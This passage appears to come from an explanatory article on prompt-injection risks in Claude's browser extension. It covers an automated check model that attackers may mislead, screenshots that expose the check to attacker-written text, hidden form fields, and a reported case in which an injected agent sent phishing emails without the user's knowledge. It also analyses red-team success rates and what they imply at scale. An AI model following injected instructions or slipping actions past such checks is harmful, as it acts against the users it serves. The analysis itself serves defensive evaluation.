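The automated check is also a model, so attackers can try to mislead it. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which had got the Claude extension to send phishing emails without the user's knowledge, argued at Black Hat that instructions and other "soft" guardrails are mostly useless. He said a smart model will always find a way around them, so developers should build limits into code. "Mostly useless" is hard to reconcile with a fall from 406 successful attacks to one. But Bargury is right that a low measured rate is not a guarantee, and detectors in other research have failed badly once attackers adapted to them.

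The screenshot helps the check by showing the context of an action, but it also exposes the check to text that the attacker may have written. The critic in Chrome, by contrast, receives only metadata about the action. A screenshot also would not show hidden form fields, such as those in the "Save draft" example.

Before releasing the check, Anthropic asked outside security experts to try to get dangerous actions past it. Its guide does not give their success rate, so the published 0.08 per cent is still the best available figure for Opus 4.8.

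Even a very low success rate matters when many people use the same product. At 0.08 per cent, one million attack attempts would produce 800 successes. Most real attacks are probably weaker than those of professional red-teamers, which would reduce the number. But Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public page can affect any agent that reads it, so an attacker does not need to target each victim separately.

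The figure of 800 also assumes that attackers spread their attempts evenly across scenarios like those in the test. The one successful attempt against Opus 4.8 came in a scenario with ten attempts, a success rate of 10 per cent. If an attacker found such a weakness and a million agents encountered it, the attack would succeed 100,000 times at that rate. One success in ten is far too little data for a forecast, but an average across scenarios can understate what a well-chosen attack could do. Users who reviewed the resulting actions might notice and report the problem before the attack succeeded that many times.

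Finally, nobody has authorised the particular action. If Claude sends an email that passes the automated check, the user has approved the task and accepted a permission mode, but has not seen that email. Anthropic still tells users that they are responsible for everything Claude does for them in the browser, including messages sent and content published. This would be easier to defend if every user had deliberately chosen automatic approval, but it is the default in the side panel, so some users will have accepted it without knowing they had a choice.
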